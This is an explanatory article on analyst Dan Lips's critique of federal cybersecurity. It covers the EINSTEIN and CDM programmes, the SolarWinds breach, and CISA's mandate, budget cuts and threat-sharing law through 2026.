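# Dan Lips on federal cybersecurity: government networks, CISA and critical infrastructure

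## Who Dan Lips is and how federal cybersecurity is organised

Dan Lips is an American policy analyst and former Senate staffer who writes on cybersecurity, national security, congressional oversight and education. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology and governance think tank that was called Lincoln Network when he joined in 2019. Most of his work on cybersecurity dates from 2020 and 2021, when Russian and Chinese spies broke into several federal agencies. In it, he repeatedly asks why the government's own networks remain vulnerable to intruders after years of costly defence programmes.

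The networks at issue are mainly those of civilian departments such as Commerce, Agriculture and Homeland Security. All three admitted in December 2020 that attackers had compromised them through software from SolarWinds, an IT company whose products thousands of organisations used. No single official or agency is in charge of defending these networks, and Lips helped write two of the laws that divide the job.

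### From the FBI to the Senate to a think tank

From 2000 to 2010, Lips worked mostly on education at think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation. He then became an FBI analyst focused on cybersecurity and intelligence. In 2011 he joined the staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which oversees the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the general management of the federal government. He stayed until 2019, according to the notice Lincoln Network (2019) published when it hired him.

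Lips's years as a Senate staffer shaped most of what he later wrote. He directed homeland security policy for the committee's majority staff and also served on its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dan Lips* (2025). He was the lead staff author of a review of all of DHS, the last oversight report issued by Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican. Much of that work consists of reading audits and asking departments why they have not acted on them, and his later articles take much the same approach.

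Lips left the Senate to join the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, as Security Magazine's *Dan Lips Joins Internet Security Alliance* (2019) announced that February. By October he was director of cyber and national security policy at Lincoln Network.

Biographies of Lips give different titles for him, mainly because several are out of date. Lawfare's *Dan Lips* lists him as a vice president of Lincoln Network, while the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, lists him as FAI's head of policy and a senior fellow. He was head of policy in April 2024, when he introduced himself that way to a House subcommittee in *U.S. Government Accountability Office FY2025 Appropriations* (Lips, 2024). By June 2025 he was testifying as a senior fellow in *Locking in the DOGE Cuts* (Lips, 2025), and he used the same title in March 2026 in *Government Accountability Office*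 (Lips, 2026), so it is his current one.

### Two laws, and a critic with a stake in them

The basic statute is the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which makes each agency responsible for securing its own systems under central rules. By 2014 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wanted to rewrite it, and explained why in its report on the bill, *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (2014). The committee said that agencies had been filling large binders every three years to certify that their systems were safe, but that this had done little to improve security. The incidents agencies reported had also risen from 5,503 in fiscal 2006 to 48,562 in fiscal 2012, though the committee acknowledged that better detection probably accounted for some of the increase.

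It was also unclear who supervised whom. FISMA gave oversight to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In 2010 OMB passed most of that work to DHS by memorandum, without any change in the law, and in 2013 the two bodies gave agencies conflicting instructions on the same annual report. The division made practical sense, since OMB had the equivalent of two or three full-time people overseeing security for the entire government, while DHS had more than 400 people working on government networks, but it had no clear legal basis. The bill provided one and pushed agencies to replace periodic paperwork with automated, continuous monitoring.

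That report's staff list gives Lips's title as minority director of homeland security, a senior post on the Republican staff. Lincoln Network later counted the law among his legislative accomplishments. Neither document identifies the provisions he drafted. The bill became law on 18 December 2014 as Public Law 113-283. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, it largely superseded the 2002 Act. People in the field call both laws FISMA.

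A year later, Congress authorised EINSTEIN, the DHS system that inspects traffic entering and leaving civilian agency networks and blocks known threats. In January 2015, Lips and his colleagues had warned in a staff report for Coburn that the system "can only detect known fingerprints" and that malware which changed its traits could evade it. DHS nevertheless pressed Congress to authorise EINSTEIN and require agencies to use it, and Congress did so that December. In a Lincoln Network blog post of 16 December 2020, *Rethinking the Future of US Cybersecurity After the Latest Data Breach*, Lips disclosed that he and a colleague had worked on the legislation. The final text also ordered DHS to test and deploy detection methods that did not depend on recognising past attacks.

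When Lips criticised EINSTEIN after the SolarWinds breach, he was judging a programme he had helped put into law. He had put his objection in writing eleven months before Congress acted, so it was not hindsight. He also knew what lawmakers had asked for, which helps in judging whether DHS delivered it. But in his account, Congress saw the weakness and ordered a remedy, and the department failed to carry it out, which conveniently favours the people who drafted the law. One could as easily say that Congress made agencies adopt a tool it knew to be limited and trusted a testing clause to modernise it.

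The December 2020 post at least mentions Lips's work on the 2015 law, so readers can take it into account. Nine months later, Lips (2021) criticised the same programme in *Congress Is Warning That the Federal Government Remains Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, written for Lawfare, an online publication on national security and law. The author's note gives his years on the committee staff, but neither the note nor the article mentions his work on the law.

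### Who secures what

Suppose a civilian department keeps a database of farm loans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the minimum security standards that the database must meet. The department's chief information officer and the officials who own the system put those standards into practice, and someone must formally authorise the database as secure enough before it goes live. If the data leaks, the department is accountable. OMB sets the government-wide policy that the department must follow and can use its power over budgets to enforce it.

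DHS handles the operational side, mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established within the department in 2018. CISA runs the shared defences, including EINSTEIN at the edge of the network and Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) inside it. CDM is a programme of tools and dashboards that show agencies what is on their networks and what is vulnerable. CISA can also give agencies orders. When SolarWinds disclosed its breach, CISA directed civilian agencies to shut off the company's products immediately and scan their networks for signs of compromise.

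Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence, reviews the agency's compliance with FISMA every year, and GAO periodically examines how the whole framework is working. The NIST standards do not apply to national security systems.

The national cyber director, the newest part of the arrangement, is a White House official who is supposed to set strategy across the government. Congress created the post on the advice of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body it had set up to rethink national cyber policy. Chris Inglis was the first director the Senate confirmed. In September 2021 he was still describing progress in "standing up" the office (Inglis, 2021, *Testimony of the National Cyber Director*). Lips thought Inglis was well placed to lead but short of money and staff, and he asked Congress to consider giving the office more of both, and more authority. The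 White House had issued a new National Cyber Strategy by late March 2026. Commentators in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* collection welcomed it as a strong plan that would depend on its execution.

In 2021 Lips complained that responsibility for federal data was "decentralized with no single agency or office in charge." That is a fair description of the arrangement the 2014 law had confirmed. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs defended the split at the time as ordinary administrative practice, comparing it to the way the General Services Administration sets rules for federal property and leaves agencies to carry them out. The comparison works less well when an intruder can use one compromised supplier to enter several departments at once, because a lapse in property management mostly hurts the agency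 responsible for it. Lips asked in 2021 whether the structure was still appropriate and left the answer to Congress, without saying that the 2014 settlement had been a mistake.

### Why infrastructure owners are mostly asked, not told

Federal authority is weaker outside the government's own networks. Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications, whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public health. Private companies own much of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), CISA coordinates voluntary partnerships across 16 designated sectors, sometimes through another department that knows the industry better. How well a federal initiative works therefore depends heavily on whether owners choose to join, spend the money and report breaches promptly.

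Utilities have reasons to avoid investing in cybersecurity and reporting breaches. A utility that strengthens its systems pays the cost up front, while much of the benefit goes to everyone who depends on it. If it reports a breach, it may face regulatory scrutiny or a lawsuit.

The voluntary approach is a result of politics as well as private ownership, since Washington regulates plenty of private businesses. In 2012 the Obama administration sought a broad regulatory framework for private-sector cybersecurity, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2015, after years of debate, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats with one another and with the government. In the December 2020 post for Lincoln Network, Lips called this model a compromise between government and industry, based on partnership and best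 practices from NIST. There was also some compulsion at that time, since the agency CISA managed a workforce of inspectors for chemical facilities.

A stricter regime would also be hard to apply in practice, because the government has struggled to decide which assets count as critical. According to the Congressional Research Service, a DHS database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants. A later, more selective list had 1,404 entries in May 2021, including 88 in the top tier. Some states declined to nominate assets, citing the cost and their lack of expertise, and CISA told GAO that the results were of little use.

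The voluntary partnerships that Lips assessed in 2020 have since lost some of the federal arrangements that supported them. On 13 March 2025 DHS ended coordination arrangements that had allowed officials and companies to hold confidential discussions since 2006. Within days, President Trump issued an executive order asking state and local governments to take on more of the work. In early 2026 the press reported that the administration was considering a replacement for the DHS arrangements.

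### What he has written, and how he argues

His cybersecurity writing at Lincoln Network began in February 2020 with *States and Cities Could Use Billions of Unspent DHS Grants to #Protect2020* (Lips, 2020), which argued that states should spend unused homeland security grants on cyber defences before that year's election. The SolarWinds breach led him to write about broader issues. In a blog post that December, he put five questions to policymakers, on information sharing, supply chains, EINSTEIN, CISA's place in government and the level of spending. The same week, he released a report on state and local governments that were buying technology federal agencies had banned.

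In June 2021 a subcommittee of Lips's old Senate committee held a hearing on cyber threats to state and local governments. He wrote about the same subject on 28 June in a Foundation for American Innovation commentary, *Cost-Effective Policy Options to Help States Manage Growing Cybersecurity Risks* (2021). The Lawfare article on federal networks appeared on 8 September 2021.

After that his attention shifted, mainly to research security and government waste. *Congress Should Restrict Federal Use of Chinese Drones*, an August 2023 article by Schönander and Lips on the risks of Chinese-made drones in federal hands, is the closest of his later pieces to cybersecurity. In January 2024 he wrote for Fox News about American funding of research that helps China in AI. He discussed research security again that year in an interview with Temin, *Why the U.S. has to get serious about security federally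 funded research*, and in a July 2025 paper for FAI. He addressed government waste in a November 2024 article for The Hill and in his congressional testimony of 2025 and 2026.

The National Security Institute at George Mason University keeps a list of his work from July 2023 to July 2025, and nothing on it concerns the defence of federal networks. The list omits his June 2025 House testimony, so it may also omit work on that subject. Still, his detailed case against the federal approach is about five years old and predates the changes of 2025.

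Lips's method has changed less than his subjects. He collects what GAO, inspectors general and congressional committees have already established, puts it in date order, and asks why nobody has fixed the problem. He rarely offers technical findings of his own. The 2021 Lawfare article draws on reports from a House and a Senate committee, GAO audits from 2018 and 2020, an inspector general's review of DHS and testimony from a CISA official. His writing on waste relies on the same kinds of sources. In 2024 he urged Congress to fund GAO's budget request because of the money its work saves. *A Solution for Cutting Government Waste* (City Journal, 2025) argued that the new Department of Government Efficiency could find much of its savings in problems that the watchdogs had already identified.

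Lips's factual claims are well supported because he relies on audit reports. Auditors can see inside agencies in ways that an outside analyst cannot, and anyone can check his use of their reports. But relying on audits also means that his evidence lags behind events. The 2021 article, for example, uses GAO's 2018 findings on EINSTEIN's progress towards better detection.

Another limit of audits is that they often measure whether an agency has followed recommended practice. This matters more for the argument about breaches, because an agency can follow recommended practice and still be hacked. In December 2020, Lips cited a new GAO report which found that few civilian agencies had put recommended supply chain safeguards in place, but he acknowledged that those safeguards probably would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack.

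## Why federal networks stayed vulnerable: EINSTEIN, CDM and SolarWinds

Lips attributed the SolarWinds breach partly to technology. He thought neither EINSTEIN nor CDM was good enough to stop a capable foreign government. EINSTEIN could not recognise a new attack, and DHS had been slow to fix that. Agencies had not finished installing CDM, so they had incomplete information about their own networks.

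The audits he relied on support most of this, but he misread how much CDM had cost and which of the two programmes was running late.

### How EINSTEIN worked

DHS built EINSTEIN in stages. The 2003 version only logged traffic between agencies and the internet, recording which addresses communicated, through which ports, and when. In 2009 DHS added detection, which compared the traffic with known signs of attack and alerted analysts to any match. In 2013 it added blocking, which internet service providers carried out using signs of attack that DHS supplied, some of them classified.

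EINSTEIN relied on signatures for both detection and blocking. A signature is a recognisable pattern linked to an attack, such as a string of bytes from a virus. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2016), EINSTEIN had 228 sensors across government networks and more than 9,000 signatures, of which about 2,300 were active at any time. The system compared traffic reaching a sensor with the active signatures and let it through if nothing matched. A match sent an alert to DHS analysts, and if the agency had the blocking service, its provider could stop a malicious email before it arrived.

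Suppose a spy emails an infected document to an official at the Commerce Department. Investigators discover that its malware contains the byte sequence 4D 19 C3 7E, which harmless files almost never contain, and DHS turns the sequence into a signature. When the spy sends the same document to the Agriculture Department a week later, the filter blocks the email. The spy then rewrites a few lines of the program, which changes the sequence to 4D 19 C4 7E, and tries again from a new address. The malware does what it did before, but the filter finds no match and lets it through. Real signatures can be longer and cover several traits, which makes them harder to evade, but someone still has to examine an attack before writing one.

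The main alternative is anomaly detection, which records normal activity and looks for departures from it. If a payroll server began sending large files abroad at night, an anomaly detector could flag it even if the malware responsible was new. It could also flag a legitimate backup, so someone has to sort the real alarms from the false ones. NIST recommends using signatures and anomaly detection together, but in 2016 EINSTEIN used only signatures.

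EINSTEIN also missed many known vulnerabilities. GAO checked its signatures against 489 in five common programs, including Adobe Acrobat and Microsoft Office, and found that the signatures at least partly covered 29. EINSTEIN did better against 12 advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services), covering eight reasonably well and four partially.

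In its December 2018 audit, GAO reported that 13 of 23 major civilian agencies did not send all their external traffic through EINSTEIN. Officials at one agency said 20 percent of its external traffic bypassed the system. DHS had also concluded that scanning encrypted traffic was not feasible, so attackers could hide their activity in it.

### How CDM works, and how it can mislead

CDM, which DHS launched in 2012, looks for weaknesses inside a network. Automated tools find the devices connected to it and record their software and settings. A collection point compares what the tools found with what should be there, for example by checking whether a laptop's settings meet a federal benchmark. The results go to the agency's dashboard, which alerts staff to urgent problems. CISA's federal dashboard then queries the agency dashboards, so CISA and OMB can see results from across the civilian government.

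The federal dashboard is therefore only as accurate as the data it receives. An agency might have 1,000 computers but working sensors on only 800. If its dashboard shows that 40 computers lack an important security update and staff fix all 40, the dashboard will show no remaining problems. But nobody has checked the other 200, and an intruder may need only one neglected computer to get in. If the tools also count 200 laptops twice because the devices lack unique identifiers, the inventory will show 1,000 computers and look complete. The federal dashboard will then repeat the error.

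GAO found problems of this sort in 2020 at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. Lips described the three as having only partly deployed CDM. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the audit as finding that the agencies had generally installed the tools, but that none had met all the key requirements for keeping track of their equipment. An agency could therefore have the sensors and still lack reliable data. GAO's recommendations included giving hardware unique identifiers and comparing settings with benchmarks.

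### The warnings before SolarWinds

Lips's timeline starts in January 2015, when the staff report *A Review of the Department of Homeland Security’s Missions and Performance* (Coburn, 2015) warned that EINSTEIN relied on recognizing known attacks. Later that year, news broke of a breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, that affected millions of current and former federal employees. When SolarWinds disclosed its own breach five years later, Lips used the OPM breach to gauge how much damage it might do.

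In December 2015 Congress passed the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which Lips had helped draft. It required agencies to use EINSTEIN on all traffic between their systems and the outside world. It also required DHS to look beyond signatures and deploy new methods "when appropriate", which left the department broad discretion over how much to do and when.

A month later, GAO published its finding that EINSTEIN had only a limited ability to detect malicious activity. Lips cites this as evidence that the problem was well known. His case is stronger than he makes it, because GAO had already circulated a restricted version of the audit in November 2015, before Congress acted. That earlier version also makes the decision to require EINSTEIN at every agency harder to defend.

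His account of the 2018 audit is less reliable. In the December 2020 post for Lincoln Network, he wrote that DHS had made no progress in updating EINSTEIN as Congress required. GAO gave DHS more credit, reporting that the department had carried out five of the nine recommendations from 2016 and that officials said they were adding functions to catch malicious traffic that signatures missed. The progress was modest, since one of the five recommendations had asked DHS only to study whether anomaly detection was feasible.

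Lips also quoted GAO on a planned capability to "identify any anomalies", due by the end of 2022, and presented it as a long-delayed upgrade to EINSTEIN. The passage actually describes the third phase of CDM, a different programme to which the 2015 law also required DHS to add advanced detection tools. He was right that DHS was years behind. It had planned to provide that phase to 97 percent of agencies in fiscal 2017, but by late 2018 it expected full operation five years later than that.

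### How the SolarWinds attack got through

SolarWinds sold Orion, a product for managing networks. The attackers planted malware in an Orion update, and customers installed it as a routine update from a trusted supplier, which gave the attackers a way into their networks. SolarWinds said the attack had put the systems of 18,000 customers at risk, though the attackers exploited far fewer of them. The federal count stood at three departments when Lips wrote his first post. It has since settled at "at least nine federal agencies", the figure that Starks (2026) still uses in *What's next for CISA's CDM program*.

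EINSTEIN had little chance of stopping the SolarWinds attack. The malicious code was new, so no signature existed for it. Route Fifty's *In search of a smarter Einstein* (2021) pointed out that the code arrived inside a trusted update. *Can There Ever Be Normalcy in Cyberspace*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, adds that the attackers worked from infrastructure inside the United States and that widespread encryption limited what EINSTEIN could inspect.

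CDM would probably not have alerted agencies to the breach either. Orion was legitimate software, and an agency that installed its updates promptly would have looked well run on a dashboard. CDM could help afterwards by showing which machines were running Orion. But Matt House, who manages CDM, said in 2026 that the breach had taught officials they lacked a "common operating picture" for coordinating a response across agencies.

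FireEye, a private security company whose own systems the attackers had also entered, discovered the intrusion. Senator Rob Portman, the senior Republican on Lips's old committee, called the episode a failure of EINSTEIN, the government's "frontline defense program", according to the trade news site Utility Dive. EINSTEIN did not detect the attack, but thousands of organisations outside government, with their own defences, had installed the same update, and FireEye was the one that found it. SolarWinds is therefore weaker evidence of a specifically federal failing than Portman suggested.

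It was not an unforeseeable attack, however. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, identified seven comparable incidents from the previous decade.

### The evidence in the 2021 article

When Lips published his article in Lawfare in September 2021, he could draw on new assessments from two congressional committees. In July, the House Appropriations Committee wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about adversaries getting around existing security tools, or even using them to gain access. In August, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee gave large federal agencies an average grade of C- for cybersecurity and found little progress since 2019.

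The Senate grade fits what other reviewers had found. GAO reported that inspectors general judged only 6 of 23 major civilian agencies to have effective information security programmes for fiscal 2017. Neither result measures how many attacks an agency would stop, but both suggest the problem went well beyond EINSTEIN.

Lips overstates how much the government had spent on EINSTEIN and CDM. His article's subtitle refers to the government "spending more than $16 billion", which combines an estimated lifetime cost of more than $6 billion for EINSTEIN with more than $10 billion for CDM. He says GAO estimated that CDM had cost that much "to date", but GAO's estimate was about $10 billion through 2031. Much of the $16 billion had therefore not yet been spent. DHS had spent just over $1.2 billion on EINSTEIN by the end of fiscal 2014, and Congress provided another $870 million for 2017 and 2018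 combined. The government had still spent billions on the two programmes, which is enough for his argument.

Lips's most damaging example is DHS itself. The department's inspector general found that it had spent $180 million deploying CDM in its own offices, which still were not using it effectively. DHS could not yet rely on its dashboard to manage cyber risks in real time, even though it ran the programme for every other civilian agency. A CISA official told Congress that EINSTEIN's technology had "grown somewhat stale over time", and the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, promised to review both programmes.

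### Lips's diagnosis and the committees' remedies

On new technology, Lips mostly repeats the committees' suggestions. The House appropriators wanted DHS to study tools such as instant anomaly detection, analysis of user behavior, and activity logs that an intruder cannot alter. The Senate committee wanted a plan for updating EINSTEIN and a justification of its cost. It also wanted DHS to help agencies buy commercial endpoint detection, which monitors individual computers and servers for suspicious activity. Lips does not say which of these he prefers or whether any would have caught the SolarWinds intruders.

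Lips himself traces the problem to how the government works. He asks whether the rules for large technology purchases let agencies keep pace with attackers and whether the division of responsibility still makes sense, and he says agencies and Congress need more skilled people. He wants the technical weaknesses fixed first, but thinks Congress will keep facing the same trouble if it stops there. He offers little direct evidence for this explanation, but the audits contain quite a lot.

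Responsibility for EINSTEIN was divided between DHS and the agencies. DHS told GAO that agencies were responsible for sending their traffic to EINSTEIN's sensors, but in 2016 GAO found that DHS had given them no guidance on how to do it. DHS also said it had sent 74 EINSTEIN-related alerts to five agencies in fiscal 2014, but the agencies had records of only 56 and considered 31 of those timely and useful.

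Development also appears to have been slow. DHS first asked for money to build EINSTEIN's information-sharing function in 2010 but did not authorise the work until August 2015. A staff shortage affected the response to SolarWinds, according to an inspector general's report covered in Defense Daily's *SolarWinds Breach Revealed Shortcomings At CISA, DHS IG Report Shows*. The report also found that CISA lacked secure communications and enough secure office space, so better recruitment would have solved only part of the problem.

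### Was EINSTEIN ever meant to stop this?

DHS told critics that EINSTEIN was never supposed to protect federal networks alone. Lips reports that the department had warned that the programme "will never be able to block every cyber attack". Officials told GAO in 2016 that they had always intended it to rely on signatures and provide a baseline, while each agency remained responsible for its own defences. This approach is known as defence in depth, in which an organisation uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may work. On that view, a single attack getting past EINSTEIN does not prove that the system was a bad investment.

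Layers of defense help most when they work differently. GAO noted that many agencies already had commercial products that matched traffic against signatures, as EINSTEIN did, and DHS officials acknowledged that those products probably used more signatures. New malware that evades one set of signatures is likely to evade the other. EINSTEIN was more useful to agencies whose own tools were poor.

DHS officials told GAO that the system's overall intent was to protect against foreign governments, which often exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. The same officials said they could not identify such flaws until someone announced them. Lips's criticism is hard to answer here, because a system that depends on prior knowledge of flaws is a strange choice for stopping attackers who specialise in exploiting unknown ones.

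Still, EINSTEIN was useful once the SolarWinds attack was known. CISA loaded signatures of the attack into the system, which then helped to identify suspicious traffic from a handful of civilian agencies. Miller's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack* quotes an assessment that called it "extremely useful" for this purpose. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, argued before the Senate for improving the programme rather than scrapping it. Lips does not mention EINSTEIN's usefulness here in either piece, though it depended on FireEye having found the attack first.

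It is also unclear whether DHS could have solved the problem by spending more. Analysts told Route Fifty that rebuilding EINSTEIN to catch unknown threats would cost far too much, and that adding other tools was more realistic. Lips shows convincingly that the existing system could not have caught the SolarWinds malware, but not that the upgrade Congress ordered in 2015 would have caught it. An attack through a trusted supplier might well have got past anomaly detection too.

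### What replaced EINSTEIN

CISA has since retired the parts of EINSTEIN that Lips criticised. CISA says it shut down the signature-based detection and blocking functions in 2024 and kept the original 2003 system, which records traffic flows. Analysts use those records to look for suspicious activity and investigate confirmed incidents. CISA says this remaining part is not meant to be an agency's main means of detecting intruders. Agencies can also use CISA's Protective DNS service, which screens the internet addresses their computers look up.

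Much of the money was meant for analysis. CISA requested $424.9 million for 2024 to launch a Cyber Analytics and Data System, Federal News Network (2023) reported. The system combines data from different sources and gives analysts tools to search it. An analyst might then connect a strange login at one department with unusual traffic at another, which a filter checking each message against a list could not do. This is much closer to what Lips and the committees had asked for, although it helps only if agencies supply good data and CISA has enough people to examine it.

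### Where CDM stands in 2026

CDM has survived and become more important. GAO's 2025 review found that it was meeting two of its four goals: reducing known weaknesses and improving the response to incidents. Officials at 22 of the 23 agencies surveyed said it had helped them reduce their exposure to attack, a better record than Lips's article suggests. The three agencies in GAO's 2020 audit had also fixed most of the problems it found, though the Indian Health Service still had two recommendations outstanding in May 2025.

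The data remained unreliable, however. Twenty of the 23 agencies reported trouble with data quality or with combining data, and 16 had problems with their hardware inventories, such as devices counted twice. Three said they had to correct the CDM data every time they used it for their annual security reports. Twenty-one had not fully implemented the parts of CDM that cover network security and data protection, and several said they were waiting for guidance from CISA, which promised a roadmap by the end of 2026.

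Divided authority also still limits what CISA can do. The White House wanted CISA to have access to agencies' endpoint detection tools so that it could hunt for intruders across the government. By March 2025, five of the major agencies had fully joined that effort and five had partly joined. CISA told GAO that it could not force the rest to take part.

Some current complaints about CDM are close to Lips's. *CDM 2.0* (July 2026), from the critical infrastructure think tank ICIT, argued that compliance reporting had often shaped the programme more than active defence had. In September the programme's deputy manager, Richard Grabowski, said, "We have to get faster." Mike Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, told the same event that the government could no longer choose a set of tools and "move on for the next 10 years". This is more or less Lips's complaint about acquisition,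 and Duffy is in a position to act on it.

CISA is replacing CDM's approved product list with a new catalogue, and in August it was considering a single contract for software purchases that start at about $600 million a year, according to SC Media's *CISA explores single contract for cybersecurity software purchases* (2026). CDM still has $302.6 million for procurement in an account that runs through 2028, according to OMB budget records (2026), and the administration's 2027 request would add $66 million, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

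A breach at DHS in 2026 suggests that better detection will not be enough. Around mid or late May, someone noticed suspicious activity on the Homeland Security Information Network, which officials were using to support World Cup matches. The department twice dismissed it as a false alarm before confirming a breach, according to *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026). EINSTEIN's critics had worried about attacks that set off no alarm, but in this case people misjudged the alarm they had. A new detection system could make that problem worse if it produces more alerts than staff can properly investigate.

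## CISA's role and federal help for states and infrastructure

Lips also thought Congress had given CISA too many jobs. In December 2020 the agency had 2,700 positions and a budget of $1.5 billion. It had to help defend every civilian department's network, share threat data with companies, support election officials, manage chemical plant inspectors and lead national efforts on school safety. In a post for Lincoln Network that month, Lips asked "whether the small agency is being asked to do too much". For comparison, he noted that the federal government spent $10 billion a year on Head Start, a preschool programme.

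Lips suggested that Congress cut back CISA's duties and perhaps make it an independent agency outside DHS. He did not specify which duties should go, who would take them over, or whether a president could dismiss the new agency's head at will. The question of dismissal has since become important.

Lips also thought the government should spend more on cybersecurity. The White House had requested $18.8 billion for fiscal 2021, the same as the year before, and OMB counted only $8.5 billion of that as directly managing cyber risk. White House economists had estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That is a large problem, but the estimate doesn't measure how much of the loss another billion dollars would prevent. Lips thought savings elsewhere could help pay for the increase, noting that GAO's scrutiny of the Pentagon had saved an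 estimated $275 billion since 1999.

### CISA since 2025

CISA has lost more than 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office, according to Matishak (2026) in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*. McKay (2026) reported in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and that Congress agreed to about $300 million.

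The White House wants to cut CISA further in fiscal 2027. Cybersecurity Dive put the reduction at $386 million and 867 positions, while other reports give $707 million or $361 million. CyberScoop (2026) suggested that the figures differ because the budget documents used different starting points, as Congress had not yet passed the Department of Homeland Security's 2026 funding when officials wrote them.

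Even after those cuts, CISA would have 2,865 positions and about $2.49 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than it had when Lips called it small. But if 1,000 departures made up a third of the workforce, only about 2,000 employees remained. The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, has been trying to hire several hundred more.

The 2027 request would end CISA's work on chemical safety, which Lips gave as an example of a distracting duty. It would also end the agency's election security work and shrink its nationwide force of security advisers. These cuts would narrow the agency, as Lips proposed, but he also wanted higher spending on cybersecurity and noted the praise CISA had won for its work on elections. According to the defence and technology association AFCEA, the request also includes new money for countering weapons of mass destruction, which would seem to widen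 the agency's duties again.

Lips made his proposals more than four years before the cuts began. His November 2024 article on government waste also came before them, so neither is a judgement on what Trump has done.

### The case for a smaller CISA, and for rebuilding it

The administration argues that CISA should concentrate on core cybersecurity and leave more to states and localities. It claims in its budget justification that this would save money "without diminishing organizational effectiveness". In August 2026, CISA gave a similar reason for ending six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, calling them redundant.

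Republicans have long complained that CISA's work against online disinformation singled out conservatives and infringed on free speech. The Biden administration denied this but said it had ended the work.

Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run CISA, told senators at his confirmation hearing, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," though he said he would ask for more if his analysis showed a need (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). The history of EINSTEIN gives his view some support, since DHS spent heavily on a system that could not recognise new attacks.

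Critics say CISA has already lost too much to do its job. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who helped shape earlier cyber policy, told McKay that if there is a point at which the agency stops functioning, "We've reached it." He described small water utilities with about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. Such a utility is unlikely to replace a free federal assessment with a commercial one. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council added that the military is not responsible for defending civilian networks, so it would not automatically take over CISA's work.

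Nobody has yet measured the damage from CISA's staffing cuts. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked GAO to investigate in August 2026, saying that little was known about the effects. There are some signs of a decline, however. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said CISA was issuing fewer alerts and blamed a shortage of staff and money (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

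The administration has partly conceded the point. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that his department planned to rebuild portions of CISA, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. The budget he was presenting would also eliminate 867 CISA positions. Brooking called the combination of new hiring and deeper cuts "deeply confused".

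### Would independence have helped?

The record DHS shutdown from 14 February to 30 April 2026 is one good argument for taking CISA out of the department. It happened because Congress could not agree on immigration enforcement. CISA has little to do with immigration, and as a separate agency it might have escaped that dispute.

Moving CISA out of DHS would not by itself have protected its director's job or stopped the White House from proposing cuts to the agency. In 2020 Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs publicly affirmed that year's election was secure. To prevent such a dismissal, Congress would have had to restrict the president's power to fire the director, and Lips did not propose that.

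CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after months of waiting. In November, Trump chose LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio declined to say who won the 2020 election and denied that anyone had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination. A hold is a senator's objection that can delay a vote, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

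### How companies share threat data

CISA depends on companies to tell it what they see on their own networks. The 2015 information-sharing law is meant to encourage this by reducing the legal risk of sharing.

Suppose a hospital chain finds that ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, is contacting a server at a particular internet address. The chain sends the address to CISA, whose Automated Indicator Sharing programme passes it on to the other participants. A water utility then blocks the address before the same gang attacks the utility. The law's protection from lawsuits also covers antitrust claims, which matters when competing companies share data directly.

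Lips doubted that the arrangement had achieved what Congress wanted. He cited an inspector general's finding that CISA had made only "limited progress" in improving data quality and attracting participants. The programme had about 200 non-federal participants in 2018. CISA lacked staff to run it, and participants shared little with the government in return.

These problems probably reinforce one another. If few companies contribute, the data is less useful, so others have less reason to join. Poor data is also hard to act on. A utility that receives a suspicious address with no explanation cannot easily tell whether blocking it would cut off a legitimate service.

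The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted to require defence contractors to share threat intelligence. Lips urged Congress to take up provisions based on the commission's work, including a process for intelligence agencies to ask federal partners what information they needed.

The law has since become part of the dispute over CISA. Its protections expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between renewing them briefly and letting them lapse. The latest stopgap runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

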